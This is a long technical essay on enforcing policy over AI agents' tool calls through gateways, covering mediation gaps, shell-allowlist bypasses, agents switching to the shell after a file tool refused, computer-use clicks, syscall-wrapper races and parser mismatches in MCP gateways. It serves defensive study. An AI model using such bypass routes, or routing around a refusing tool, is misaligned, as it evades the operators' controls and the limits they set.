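The comparison with library wrappers can exaggerate the danger. A program skips a wrapper by executing instructions, but a language model only produces text. If the harness accepts only structured calls and runs its hook on each one, the model can't skip the hook, even when it follows an injected instruction. The model can skip it if its output runs as code in the same process, as in a framework that executes generated Python there, or if the agent can change the harness's files. In one of Son's examples, the developer never imported the safety library, and the program passes the model's plan straight to a shell. The safety mechanism isn't invoked in that case either,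 but the cause is the developer's oversight rather than an attack by the agent.

Moving only the decision elsewhere, as AEGIS does, doesn't help much either, because a call that skips the hook never reaches the decision service. Son classifies Microsoft's toolkit, which also comes with adapters for more than 20 agent frameworks, as an in-process library. This is only partly fair, because Son's objection doesn't apply when a company runs the toolkit as a separate proxy instead of loading it into the agent's program.

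### Governed MCP's 59 paths

Son puts the gateway in the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system. Agents run in a sandbox as WebAssembly, a portable program format. They can affect the system only through host functions, a fixed set of functions that the kernel provides, and they cannot address the gateway's memory. An agent therefore cannot replace the gateway's check, whereas code running in the same process as the check could.

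The first version of the paper claimed 123 paths from agent to system, all of them mediated. The July 2026 revision withdraws that claim and reports that a rebuilt test program lists 59 paths, 43 of which pass through the gateway.

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Read-only | No governed resource | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
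| System calls | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| All paths | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The 43 mediated paths are 15 host functions, 20 MCP tools and eight system calls. Son judges that ten of the remaining 16 need no decision. Five only read metadata, such as the list of available tools, and five touch no resource that the policy governs. The other six, the system calls put, fetch, kv_set, kv_get, send_msg and recv_msg, are the real gaps. Judging by their names, they store and retrieve data and exchange messages, which a policy would normally cover. Son has deferred gating them to a later milestone.

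An attacker needs only one useful path, so 43 out of 59 does not amount to a security score of 73 percent. The paths an agent can use depend on where it runs. According to the paper's threat model, code in the WebAssembly sandbox cannot make system calls, so the six gaps concern programs that run outside the sandbox. If all agents run inside it, they cannot use the gaps, and the claim of mediation is fairly strong. A native program on the same operating system would have six unchecked ways to reach a resource.

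The read-only category is open to dispute, because Saltzer and Schroeder required a check on every access to every object, and a list of tools is an object too. The count is also slightly inconsistent. Elsewhere the paper describes 15 basic host functions that go through the check, one function for calling tools that also enters the gateway, and two that only list or describe tools. That would make 16 mediated and two read-only, instead of 15 and three. The discrepancy, which readers can spot only because the paper gives the categories, doesn't affect the total or the six gaps.

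*Governed MCP* is a preprint by one independent researcher about their own system. The test program ran during a single boot. For the 20 MCP tools, it requested verdicts from the gateway without executing anything, and it also confirmed that the gateway denied one dangerous call. The list covers only synchronous calls, and the argument depends on the correctness of the compiler that isolates WebAssembly code. Connecting to external MCP servers over the web is future work, so the 59 routes do not include the one that most commercial gateways serve.

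Mediation also doesn't ensure that the gateway makes the right decisions. Son wrote and labelled 101 calls, all of which reached the gateway. It allowed 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 benign ones.

The revised claim is weaker than the original but much more useful, because someone else can examine the list and dispute an entry. A claim of complete mediation needs such a list and a stated deployment: where the agent runs, which tools and servers it has, and which credentials it can reach. ARM's claim, for instance, depends on a deployment in which no other path exists. The shop's list would have been short when the agent had three remote tools. Adding run_shell made it out of date, and a new version of MCP or the harness could do the same.

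Testing can confirm the listed routes but has trouble finding missing ones. Son's tests compare calls with the gateway's counters, which shows whether a known route passes through the gateway. A call that bypasses the gateway leaves the counters unchanged. To find unlisted routes, an operator needs a record kept outside the gateway. The shop could compare the gateway's log with the refund service's. A refund with no matching decision in the gateway's log would have come by an unlisted route, though the shop would discover this only after paying it.

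### Credentials that only the gateway holds

For many remote services, the operator can close the unlisted routes without finding them first. Suppose the refund service accepts only one credential, and only the gateway has it. The service then rejects any request that bypasses the gateway, whether it comes from a script, an in-process function or an unregistered server. AWS's arrangement, in which the gateway adds the password, has this effect if the password exists nowhere else.

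Copies of the old credential may survive in environment variables, configuration files or the settings of a local server that somebody tried out months ago, so the safest course is to issue a new credential when the gateway takes over and cancel the old one. The service must also refuse any other access the agent could use, such as the support worker's own login in an open browser. And the agent must not be able to read the gateway's stored credentials, which is harder to ensure if both run on the same machine.

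MCP complicates the arrangement because servers hold credentials too. A server may not use the client's credentials for a third-party service, and it must not share credentials it obtains through URL mode. These rules protect tokens from misuse, but they also mean that the refund server, rather than the gateway, may hold the credential needed to issue refunds. The refund server must then reject every caller except the gateway. MCP does not guarantee this, because authorization is optional and a server without it may accept calls from anyone who can connect.

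Even a gateway that holds the only credentials for the services it protects leaves two large gaps. First, the agent can act on its own machine. Deleting a file, changing source code or stopping a program there needs only the user account the agent already runs under. Second, some services do not authenticate callers. These include public websites, and may include a company's internal services that trust any machine on its network. To cover these gaps, the operator has to restrict the agent's process or force its network traffic through a checkpoint.

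If the gateway alone held the refund password, the shop's run_shell could no longer issue a refund. It could still delete the ticket archive if the archive was on the same disk and the agent's account could write to it.

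## Shells, code interpreters and screen control

Although the HIS 6000 series failed Anderson's three requirements, he thought the Air Force could install a secure query system on it, even for users with different clearances. The query system would need a built-in reference validation mechanism that checked every reference to the database. Users would have only the query system's own facilities, which could not allow general programming. The main remaining risk was that somebody working on the query system, or on the software beneath it, could plant a hidden entry, so Anderson wanted all those people cleared and highly reliable.

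The ban on programming is essential because queries, unlike programs, have a fixed form. The software that interprets a query can therefore identify the requested records before fetching any. Anderson expected a software interpreter to suffice as the monitor for a query system, but thought general programming would need hardware checks.

The shop's first three tools amount to a small query system, because the gateway can compare each argument with a rule. Adding run_shell lets the agent do general programming. A shell is a general-purpose tool, meaning its name and argument types do not determine what it can do. Code interpreters and mouse and keyboard control are also general-purpose tools.

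### The shop's rules after run_shell

Suppose the shop has put a hook in the harness, so every run_shell call now reaches the gateway, and the gateway allows it. The shell runs under the agent's account on a machine that has internet access and holds the ticket archive. The rules for the other tools have not changed, so issue_refund still cannot pay more than $50. The shop wanted to limit refunds, but this rule applies only to calls to issue_refund.

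| What the shop wants | What enforced it before | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $50 | Cap on the amount in issue_refund | Only if the shell cannot reach a credential that the refund service accepts |
| Customer data goes only to the ticket's author | Recipient rule for send_email | No, a program can send data to any server it can reach |
| A record of every ticket the agent reads | Gateway's log of read_ticket calls | No, a program can open the archive directly |
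| Tickets stay as customers wrote them | No tool could change a ticket | No, if the agent's account can write to the archive |

The shop never wrote a rule for the last row because leaving out the tool was already a restriction. The shell removes every restriction of that kind at once.

The general point is easy to state with sets. Let E(t) be the set of effects that permitted calls to tool t can produce. An agent with tools t₁ to tₙ can produce at least

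E(t₁) ∪ E(t₂) ∪ … ∪ E(tₙ)

and possibly more by combining them. A stricter rule on issue_refund shrinks only E(issue_refund). If E(run_shell) contains a $5,000 refund, the union contains it too, however strict the rule on issue_refund is.

### Why the text of a command cannot settle the matter

One remedy is a rule for run_shell that allows harmless commands and denies harmful ones. The gateway receives the whole command as text, but the text may not be enough to tell which commands are harmful.

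No rule can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete the ticket archive. For any program P that only calculates, someone could write a second program that runs P and then deletes the archive. The second program deletes the archive exactly when P finishes, so a rule that could always predict the deletion could also determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

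A checker that always returns an answer must therefore refuse some harmless commands, allow some harmful ones, or do both.

The theorem matters less in practice than it might seem. Real machines have finite memory and a gateway can impose a time limit, so the question can be answered in principle, though finding the answer may take as long as running the program. Most shell commands are also short and unlike the programs in Turing's proof. The theorem applies to programs in general, so a checker can still be exact for a sufficiently restricted language. A more common problem is that a command's text leaves out much of what determines its effect. A command that runs a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain at that moment, and another command may run a program it has just downloaded.

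### Allowlists in coding agents

Makers of coding agents face this problem because their users do not want to approve every command by hand. They usually compromise with an allowlist of commands that run without a prompt, such as those that list a directory or print a file. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass such approval checks. Of these, 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and the other 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces three separately filed OpenClaw flaws to the same assumption, that parsing a command's text reveals what the command does.

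Li tested the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents. Each checker judged a command. The Bash shell ran the same text in an isolated container while monitors recorded which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a command whose observed effects broke the policy.

Some violations came from parsing. The checker splits the text into commands with its own parser, then passes the original text to the shell, which splits it again. If the two results differ, the checker has approved something other than what runs. In Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, a fault in a parsing library that both tools use hid a second command from the checker, so even rules that explicitly denied that command did not apply.

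In all eight agents, Li found violations that better parsing would not have prevented. The checker correctly identified the program the shell would run, and that program was on the allowlist because people use it to inspect files. But with certain arguments, it also writes a file or starts another program. Mistral Vibe had hand-written guards for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the 55 test commands of this kind.

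Codex CLI's operating-system sandbox, in read-only mode, prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases. But when a command matched one of the user's allow rules, Codex CLI ran it without the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 commands matched. A developer who added rules to let inspection programs run without a prompt therefore also removed the protection that kept those programs from writing to files.

Li also measured how often the checkers held back harmless commands. In the following table, the 55 commands use only programs on the allowlist but write files or start other programs, while the 161 commands only read. Cline, which allowed 44 of the 55, is missing because its check ran in a different mode for the harmless commands.

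| Checker | Policy-breaking commands allowed, of 55 | Harmless commands held back, of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 47 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 41 | 6 |
| OpenCode | 41 | 4 |
| Roo Code | 41 | 4 |
| Codex CLI | 39 | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 20 | 28 |
| Continue | 9 | 18 |

Most rows show the trade-off, but undecidability does not explain all of the errors. Codex CLI held back the most harmless commands and still allowed 39 policy-breaking ones, while Continue did better on both counts. Much of the failure comes from ordinary omissions that a better checker could avoid. The rates are also a poor guide to everyday commands, because Li chose the 55 cases from programs' manuals for their ability to exploit this weakness.

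The flaws could also be exploited when models drove the complete products. Li first gave the models the command directly, using seven agents with restrictions configured. The forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In six of DeepSeek's nine other trials, the model made no shell call, so the approval check was not what prevented the effect. Li also tested two of the agents with instructions hidden in a project's README file. GPT-5.6 Luna produced the targeted effect in all nine of those trials and DeepSeek in three of nine.

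### What happened when a file tool refused

*Ring-0 by Default*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026; a different Li), tested the union of tools more directly, in 13 experiments on Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. All three used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, in fresh containers with no route to the internet. The study tested each permission mode separately: the default, one that permits edits, and a "bypass" mode with the fewest checks.

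The study used two main kinds of run. In scripted runs, a script replaced the model and issued the harness's own tool calls, to test what the harness blocks regardless of the model's behavior. Real-model runs let the model choose its own actions, to test whether the risky action happens in practice. The researchers repeated each real-model test five times. They judged the outcome by the container's state, not the tool's reply, and counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action.

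In the first experiment, the agent was asked to write a marker file outside its workspace, the directory set aside for the task. In scripted runs in bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, even when the script disguised the path. The file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI did not block it in that mode, and the shell could write the file under all three agents. In the other two modes, a sandbox in the operating system's kernel blocked the write in Codex CLI, and an approval prompt blocked it in Claude Code.

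With the real model, Gemini CLI wrote the file through its shell in all five runs, four of them after the file tool had refused. There was no attacker or injected instruction. When one tool failed, the model tried another, which is what developers usually want from an agent. A refusal by one tool is therefore a weak control if the harness also offers a shell, because the refusal prompts the model to look for another way.

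Li and colleagues conclude that the three products enforce boundaries per tool rather than per process. This is a little too broad for the write test, since Codex CLI's kernel sandbox does restrict the process in its ordinary modes. Users who choose bypass mode have also asked for fewer checks, but Gemini CLI's remaining check is worrying because someone who sees the file tool refuse a path could reasonably assume the agent cannot write there.

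In the second experiment, the agent had to fetch a page from an internal host, a machine that ordinary web access should not reach. The fetch tools built into Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the host's address. Codex CLI has no built-in fetch tool, so its model uses the shell. In scripted runs, a shell command reached the internal host under all three. In runs with the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached it five times out of five and Gemini CLI's agent reached it once out of five, while Claude Code's agent never tried.

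There were too few real-model runs to rank the three products reliably or to conclude that Claude Code's zero reflects protection. For five successes in five runs, the researchers give a 95 percent interval with a lower end of 57 percent, so the true rate could be little better than even. By the same formula, one success in five is consistent with any rate from about 4 to 62 percent, and no attempts in five with any rate up to about 43 percent. All three products used the same model, so the difference probably comes from their system prompts, tools and tool descriptions, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

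The scripted runs do not have this weakness because their results do not depend on chance. They show that the shell was unchecked in the tested versions and settings, which is the most important finding for a gateway. The real-model runs also show that a current model will sometimes use the shell this way unprompted.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, a larger test with 2,500 trials of six coding agents on 23 tasks. They planted misleading instructions and malicious resources in each task but left an honest way to complete it. Restricting commands reduced the number of successful attacks, but agents could sometimes still carry out the forbidden operation using permitted tools or commands.

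### Clicks and keystrokes

Li and colleagues excluded agents that operate a browser or a desktop. Such an agent typically receives a screenshot and returns mouse and keyboard actions, such as a click at (640, 410). Unlike a shell command, this call has simple arguments that a gateway can parse without error, but they don't identify an object or an operation. The same click could issue a refund or close a window, depending on what the screen shows.

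If the shop's agent used the refund service's web page, the $50 rule would have no identifiable refund amount to check. The agent would type digits in one call and click in another, and "5000" could be an amount or the end of a phone number. A rule could forbid part of the screen, but it could fail if a window moved. A stream of clicks doesn't identify the object or the kind of access, both of which Anderson's access matrix requires.

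Several recent designs try to recover the missing information. One source is the accessibility tree, a structured description of the interface that operating systems provide to screen readers and similar software. According to *Tactile* (2026), an element in the tree may have a role such as button or text field, a readable name, a value, a state such as enabled or selected, a place in the hierarchy and a set of supported actions. Software can have the operating system press a particular button instead of sending a click to a point on the screen. With this information, a gateway could block a press of "Issue refund" while the field named "Amount" holds more than 50.

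That rule is better but fragile. The shop would have to write it for one specific page, revise it after each redesign, and cover the Enter key if that also submits the form. The names come from the application or the web page, so a hostile page could put a harmless name on a harmful button. Even an accurate name such as "Continue" may give little indication of what the button does.

The tree can also omit or misrepresent the agent's target, according to *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), and an element's label or position in the tree doesn't establish that it is the same element as before. For instance, on a page that lists several tickets, every row may have a button called "Issue refund", and the third row may belong to another customer after the page refreshes. *Hybrid Computer Use* keeps its own references to elements and looks each one up in the live interface before acting. *Tactile* recommends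 trying the tree first when it is available, but not using it as the only interface.

Both designs can turn to the screen when the accessibility tree is not enough. *Hybrid Computer Use* lets the model request a screenshot, and *Tactile* can act on coordinates. This helps an agent finish its task, but the gateway again receives a click that does not identify the object it acts on. A gateway that fails closed would have to deny that click, so the agent could not use any application with a poor accessibility tree.

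In *Secure-CUA* (2026), a protected step first chooses an action in words, such as pressing a named control in the browser. A model then finds the control on the screen so that its centre can be clicked, and is instructed to report "not found" if it cannot identify one control reliably. A policy could check the named action before it becomes a click. The check would still depend on the model finding the right control, because a misplaced click would carry out an approved action on the wrong one.

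An agent can often produce the same effect by clicking, typing a command, calling a programming interface, running a script or using an MCP server. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a design that requires a converter for each route. The converter turns the action into a common record that includes the operation, resource, recipient and quantity, and the policy applies to that record. A $40 refund would receive the same decision whether the agent clicked a button or called issue_refund. Permission to use one route does not carry over to another, since the two may have different defaults.

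Zhu and Wang's reference profile has 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They corrupted the converters in 720 ways, and their tests caught every case. They also ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two implementations, and an independent checker accepted all the resulting records. These results show that the rules are consistent on a model whose routes and effects were declared in advance, but not that a converter can determine what a live agent's click will do. Zhu and Wang say the design does not interpret pixels or command strings outside the registered converters, so someone still has to write a reliable converter for every screen and command the agent may use.

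### Narrower tools and their cost

The simplest way to restore mediation is Anderson's approach of removing general programming. Suppose the shop added run_shell only to count each product's complaints every week. It could replace run_shell with a count_tickets tool that takes a product and a week, and the gateway could check both arguments. The last three rows of the shop's table would then hold again, as long as the tool's code did nothing else.

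A tool needs narrow arguments as well as a narrow name. A reporting tool that accepts any database query as text is an interpreter for the query language, so the gateway would again have to work out what a program does. For calculations that nobody can anticipate, the shop could offer a code interpreter that has a copy of the data but no network, no credentials and no access to the agent's own files. It could run any program, but the program's output could affect the shop only through another tool call.

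A support agent loses very little without a shell, but a coding agent loses far more because its work consists largely of running programs that its developers did not choose in advance. Li's *ParseGap* proposes a compromise called ShellPlan, which accepts a restricted part of Bash. It translates a command once into a structured plan, checks each program's arguments against a list of permitted forms, and starts the programs directly. No shell parses the command again, so it cannot be interpreted one way when checked and another way when run.

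ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 policy-breaking commands in six test suites and held back 12 of the 161 harmless commands. Li designed both the suites and the defence, which makes the first result less surprising. An earlier prototype without the rules on command arguments allowed 32 of the 55 commands that misuse inspection programs.

In a separate test with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a gate and in none with ShellPlan. The agents completed 93 of 100 ordinary tasks without ShellPlan and 74 with it. Under ShellPlan, the six frontier models completed 56 of 60 tasks and the four smaller ones completed 18 of 40. Stronger models seem better able to rephrase a command that ShellPlan rejects, so ShellPlan may prevent fewer ordinary tasks as models improve.

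An agent that has to change files loses more than those tasks show. In a mode meant to allow writing in the workspace, ShellPlan allowed only 2 of 20 ordinary write commands, or 4 of 20 under a broader policy. Codex CLI's sandbox allowed all 20 and still protected the project's version-control data.

Zhu and colleagues measured how the restrictions that coding agents already offer affect attack success and task completion. Cutting off the network reduced attack success from 57.1 to 0.8 percent, but task completion fell by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode reduced attack success from 8.3 to 0.8 percent and task completion by 34 points. Allowlists of commands reduced task completion only slightly, and it rose slightly with lists of forbidden commands. All of these trials used one model, GLM-5.2, and the baselines differed widely between tests, so the figures cannot be used to rank the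 restrictions. They do suggest that command lists interfere little with tasks partly because they leave the agent other ways to act, some of which an attacker can also use.

ShellPlan's formal guarantee also excludes programs that run a project's own code, such as test runners and build tools. A coding agent cannot do much without them. If the policy permits such a program, the gateway approves only its name and arguments. Any limits on what the project's code then does must come from restrictions on the running process, such as checks on its system calls.

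## When the gateway checks one thing and the tool does another

A call can reach the gateway, satisfy a narrow rule and still have an effect the rule was meant to prevent. The software that acts on the call may interpret it differently from the gateway, or something may change between the check and the action. Builders of operating-system sandboxes ran into this problem when they put checks on system calls, and some published detailed accounts of their failures.

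### Five pitfalls from the Janus sandbox

Much like Jain and Sekar's monitor, Janus confined untrusted Unix programs with a separate process that allowed or denied each sensitive system call under a written policy. If the process allowed a call, the kernel carried out the program's original request. A gateway that checks a tool call and forwards it to a server has much the same design. Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes five kinds of mistake found over several rewrites of Janus.

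One problem was that Janus at first kept its own copy of information held by the kernel, and the copy could be wrong. For example, a policy might allow a web server to listen on port 80 using TCP but not UDP, another network protocol. Janus recorded the protocol of each socket, or network endpoint, when the program created it, and looked up the record when the program asked to listen. But a Unix program can make one socket's number refer to a different socket, and Janus did not track the call that does this. It could therefore have TCP on record for a number that now referred to a UDP socket. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people looked it over, but nobody found the error until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to query the kernel each time.

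If the shop's gateway adds up the refunds on each ticket, it keeps a copy of this kind. The total is wrong as soon as a human colleague issues a refund through another program. Querying the source is harder here than it was for Janus, which could get an immediate answer from the kernel on the same machine. The gateway would have to query the refund service over the network, if the service allows such queries, and the answer could be out of date before the refund request arrives.

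Janus also duplicated the kernel's code for working out which file a path refers to, and got some cases wrong. The command checkers that Li tested in *ParseGap* failed in the same way when they parsed a command separately from the shell.

The next pitfall Garfinkel describes is overlooking indirect paths to a resource. Sandboxes usually guard the calls that open files, but a program that isn't allowed to open any file can still create one by crashing, because the kernel may write a crashed program's memory to disk. A sandboxed program may also reach a resource through other programs. Many Unix programs get user account details from a background service, and a sandboxed program that could impersonate this service could supply them with false accounts.

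Anything else a server does in response to an approved call is an indirect path around the gateway's checks. Suppose the refund service closes a ticket after a refund and emails the whole conversation to everyone copied on it. The shop's recipient rule applies to send_email, so it does not cover that message. Such paths are harder to find for a gateway than for Janus, whose builders had a single kernel to study. A gateway may connect to dozens of servers, and a tool's description doesn't have to mention its side effects.

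Race conditions took up more of Garfinkel's paper than any other pitfall. The monitor's check and the kernel's action were separate steps, and the thing checked could change between them. This interval is called a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In one example, the policy lets programs write to the files foo and bar but only read baz. At first, foo is a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, in this case bar. A program asks to open foo for writing. Janus follows the link to bar and approves. If another program points the link at baz before the kernel acts, the first program can write to baz. Resolving the link before the check does not help, because any part of the path can change afterwards.

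A gateway has the same problem when a call names something that the server will look up again. Suppose send_email took a customer number instead of an address. The gateway would look up the number, find the address of the ticket's author and approve the call, and then the mail server would look up the number again. If the customer's address changed between the two lookups, the email would go to an address that the gateway never checked. The shop can prevent this by passing the address itself in the call, which is one reason to prefer arguments that are values over arguments that are names.

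The fourth pitfall is wrongly subsetting a complex interface, which means allowing only some calls and misjudging what the remaining ones can do together. Garfinkel illustrates it with three failed attempts to end the races over symbolic links:

- Janus could stop programs from creating links to protected files. But links that already existed could do the same damage, and a program could rename them.
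- Janus could also forbid the renaming of links. A program could still rename the directory that contained them.
- Janus could refuse to open a file through a link, using an option in Linux. The option covered only the last part of the path, so a link in an earlier part still worked.

He concluded that forbidding calls could not solve the problem in general. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) notes that Linux has since added a call that can refuse links anywhere in a path. The eventual fix was therefore in the kernel rather than in a monitor.

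Mistral Vibe's hand-written guards for shell programs are a recent example of the same mistake. The comparison with Janus is weaker for the shop's first three tools, because Janus had to accept the Unix interface as it was, while the shop chooses its tools and can keep them few and simple.

Lastly, denying a call can do harm. Some Unix programs start with full administrator rights and soon make a system call to give them up. Many never check whether that call worked, so if a sandbox denies it, they keep running with full rights. The error a sandbox returns can also cause problems. On Solaris, a sandbox could only return an error meaning that the call had been interrupted, and some programs responded by retrying forever. Systrace, a later sandbox that Provos (2003) describes in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, let policy writers choose the error, such as one indicating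 that a forbidden file did not exist.

Denying an agent's call might cause harm by preventing a cleanup. If an agent shares a folder for the length of a task and a rate limit then blocks the call that would end the sharing, the folder stays open. A gateway also has to choose which error to return. Posta (2026), in *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, warns that a bare web error can make a client drop the connection, while an error in MCP's own format lets the agent continue. The gateway he works on can report a forbidden tool as unknown, which hides the tool's existence. However, unlike an ordinary program, which handles an error as its code prescribes, a model may try something nobody anticipated. Gemini CLI's agent, for example, turned to the shell after its file tool rejected a request.

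### Arguments copied twice

System-call wrappers were checks that ran inside the kernel just before and after a system call. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) calls their resemblance to a reference monitor misleading. The wrappers seemed to meet Anderson's requirements because the kernel protected them, every system call passed through them, and they were fairly small.

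The problem comes from how programs pass arguments to the kernel. They pass numbers directly, but for a longer argument, such as a file path or network address, they pass only its location in their own memory. The wrapper copies the argument from there and checks the copy. The kernel later makes its own copy and acts on that. Another thread of the program, or another program that shares its memory, can change the argument between the two copies. The wrapper may then approve one path while the kernel opens another, even if neither has a bug of its own. Jain and Sekar's user-level monitor had a defence against such changes, but Garfinkel reports that it was not completely secure.

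Watson attacked three real systems. In GSWTK, a toolkit for writing wrappers, 16 of the 23 wrappers for Unix had at least one vulnerability. He also bypassed two policies for Systrace, one that logged administrators' commands and one that confined programs to certain network addresses. In CerbNG, he caused false entries in the log of executed programs. These logs were wrong even though nobody had edited them, because the wrapper recorded the text it had copied, which differed from the command that ran.

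The size of the gap hardly mattered. In GSWTK it was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on Watson's 3.2 GHz machine. For the command log under Systrace it was over 430,000 cycles, or about 0.13 milliseconds. Watson reports that exploiting the races succeeded 100 percent of the time across the packages. An attacker who can run code on the same machine does not need much time, so a defence that only narrows the gap may do very little to stop them.

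A tool gateway avoids the simplest form of this attack. The model sends its message over a connection, so if the gateway runs as a separate process and the agent has no other access to it, the model cannot alter the message in the gateway's memory after the check. If the gateway forwards exactly the bytes it checked, the server receives what the gateway approved, which none of the wrappers Watson attacked could ensure.

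The gateway and the service can still interpret the same bytes differently. Watson distinguishes syntactic races, in which the values change, from semantic races, in which the values stay the same but their interpretation changes. Forwarding the exact bytes rules out only syntactic races. At the shop, the interpretations can differ even without a race. Suppose the refund service treats the amount as a refund per item, and the customer in ticket 4417 bought two kettles. The rule approves 40, the service receives 40, and the customer gets $80. The gateway can't control how the service interprets the amount, so somebody has to read the service's documentation or, better, test the service.

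Watson concluded that checks belong inside the kernel at the point of use. The kernel can lock an object, check the access and perform it before releasing the lock, so nothing relevant changes in between. He cautioned that this lets programmers avoid races but does not eliminate them altogether. A wrapper cannot do the same because it is separate from the kernel's own code and so cannot use the kernel's locks. A gateway is even more separate from the code that performs the action. The refund service can lock a ticket while it compares the total with the limit and pays, but the gateway usually cannot lock anything in that service.

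### Rewriting the call or performing it

Systrace tried to fix the races by normalizing each argument, which meant translating it into a standard form with absolute file paths and no symbolic links. It then applied the policy to the normalized arguments and had the kernel execute them instead of the originals. Because a normalized path contains no symbolic links, the kernel also refused to follow any. In Provos's design, the normalized arguments were stored in kernel memory, where the program could read but not change them.

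Provos believed that this prevented the races, but Watson's attacks on Systrace succeeded four years later. According to Watson, Systrace copied the arguments into a reserved area of the program's own memory, which the program's threads shared, so an attacker could change the arguments after Systrace had replaced them. The rule that the checked version must be the executed version was sound, but it required storage that the program couldn't change, which the versions Watson tested apparently lacked.

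Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum used delegation instead in *Ostia* (2004). A small kernel module stopped sandboxed programs from opening files or network connections directly. A program had to send its request to a trusted helper process, which applied the policy, opened the file itself and returned a descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. (The paper calls this helper an agent, but it is not an AI agent.) The helper acted on the same private copy of the request that it had checked, so the program could not change the request after the check. The descriptor also kept referring to the same file even if somebody later changed the name.

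Delegation still left some races, because other programs could alter file names on the shared disk while the helper was opening a file. But the helper could take the same precautions as well-written Unix programs, while a monitor that only approves calls depends on the monitored program to take them. The kernel module also needed only about 200 lines of C, compared with 1,400 in the corresponding version of Janus.

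A gateway delegates when it discards the model's message and builds its own request from the values it checked, using a credential that the agent lacks. It can then drop unexpected fields and write out every default, but it must write requests correctly as well as read them. Forwarding the original bytes avoids the risk of writing a request incorrectly, but leaves the server to interpret text that the model produced. Neither approach is clearly safer in general, and both have failed in gateways.

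### Mismatches in agentgateway and Envoy

The open-source gateway agentgateway forwards MCP calls and translates them for services that do not use MCP. In *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, security researcher Aonan Guan (2026) describes three cases in which the operation the gateway checked differed from the one the service received. The project has fixed all three.

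The translation case would affect the shop if its refund service were an ordinary web service. The gateway would turn each issue_refund call into a web request, perhaps with the ticket number in the address and the amount in a field after it. Some characters in a web address have a special function, such as starting a new field. If the gateway inserts the ticket number without encoding those characters, text supplied as the ticket number can add a second amount to the request.

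| | Ticket number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments the gateway checks | Text that contains special characters | 40 |
| Request without encoding | 4417 | 40, plus an amount from inside the ticket number |
| Request with encoding | The whole text, which matches no ticket | 40 |

The $50 rule checks only the argument named "amount", so it approves the call. But the request contains two amounts, and the service might use either. If the ticket number were encoded, the service would look for a ticket with a very unusual number and find none. Requiring the ticket number to contain only digits would also prevent the mismatch.

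Guan credits an earlier researcher with finding faults of this kind in four gateways written in different languages, which suggests the mistake is easy to make. In agentgateway, tool arguments could alter the path, query fields and headers of the translated request. Since version 0.12.0, it has encoded values in paths and queries, accepted only headers the service has declared, and prevented arguments from replacing protected headers.

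Gateways limit how much of a request they hold in memory, because a very large request could use all of it. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway gave the policy only the first part of an oversized request, without indicating that it was incomplete, and then forwarded the whole request. If the shop had a rule against emails containing the label that staff put on internal notes, the rule would have missed a label near the end of a very long email.

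The gateway now gives a policy the request body only if the body is complete. If the body is too long, the rule cannot be evaluated. A deny rule that cannot be evaluated denies nothing, so the email would still go out. The project's documentation therefore recommends an allow or require rule where a failure must block the request. The shop would have to write "allow if the complete text lacks the label" instead of "deny if the text contains the label", because an allow rule that cannot be evaluated blocks the email.

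In the last case, agentgateway could apply one server's policy to a call that went to another server. An older version of MCP lets a client continue a session by presenting an identifier. Agentgateway used the identifier to find the existing connection to a server, but took the policy from the address of the current request, without checking that the two belonged together. In Guan's test, a call passed under a policy that allowed everything and went to a server whose own policy denied everything. Agentgateway 1.4.0 stores the server with the session and rejects a mismatch. The July 2026 revision of MCP removes protocol sessions, which fixes this problem for clients that use the revision but leaves the other two problems.

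That revision also made a new mismatch possible by putting the method and the tool's name in a request's headers as well as its body. A request to the shop's server could name read_ticket in the header and issue_refund in the body. A proxy that reads only headers would approve and log a ticket lookup, while the server might pay a refund. In Watson's study, rules based only on the system call's number were safe from argument races because the wrapper and the kernel used the same copy of the number. Under the new MCP headers, however, the proxy and the server can use different copies of the operation's name.

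The specification requires any server that processes the body to verify that the headers match it. Posta considers it unwise to rely on that and recommends a gateway that compares the two itself, as agentgateway does. He is promoting his own project, but his argument is good, because if the gateway skips the comparison, enforcement depends on every server behind it doing the check correctly.

A gateway that reads the message body can still misread it. Names in MCP messages are case-sensitive, but GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) reports that Envoy AI Gateway ignored case and so altered some messages. GCVE's entry for the same flaw indicates that the gateway parsed each tool call, applied its checks and then re-encoded the call for the server. An inspection tool in front of Envoy could therefore ignore a field with a wrongly capitalized name, and Envoy could then turn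 that field into a real argument. The two checks together gave less protection than the operator would expect because they parsed the message differently.

### Changes between the plan and the action

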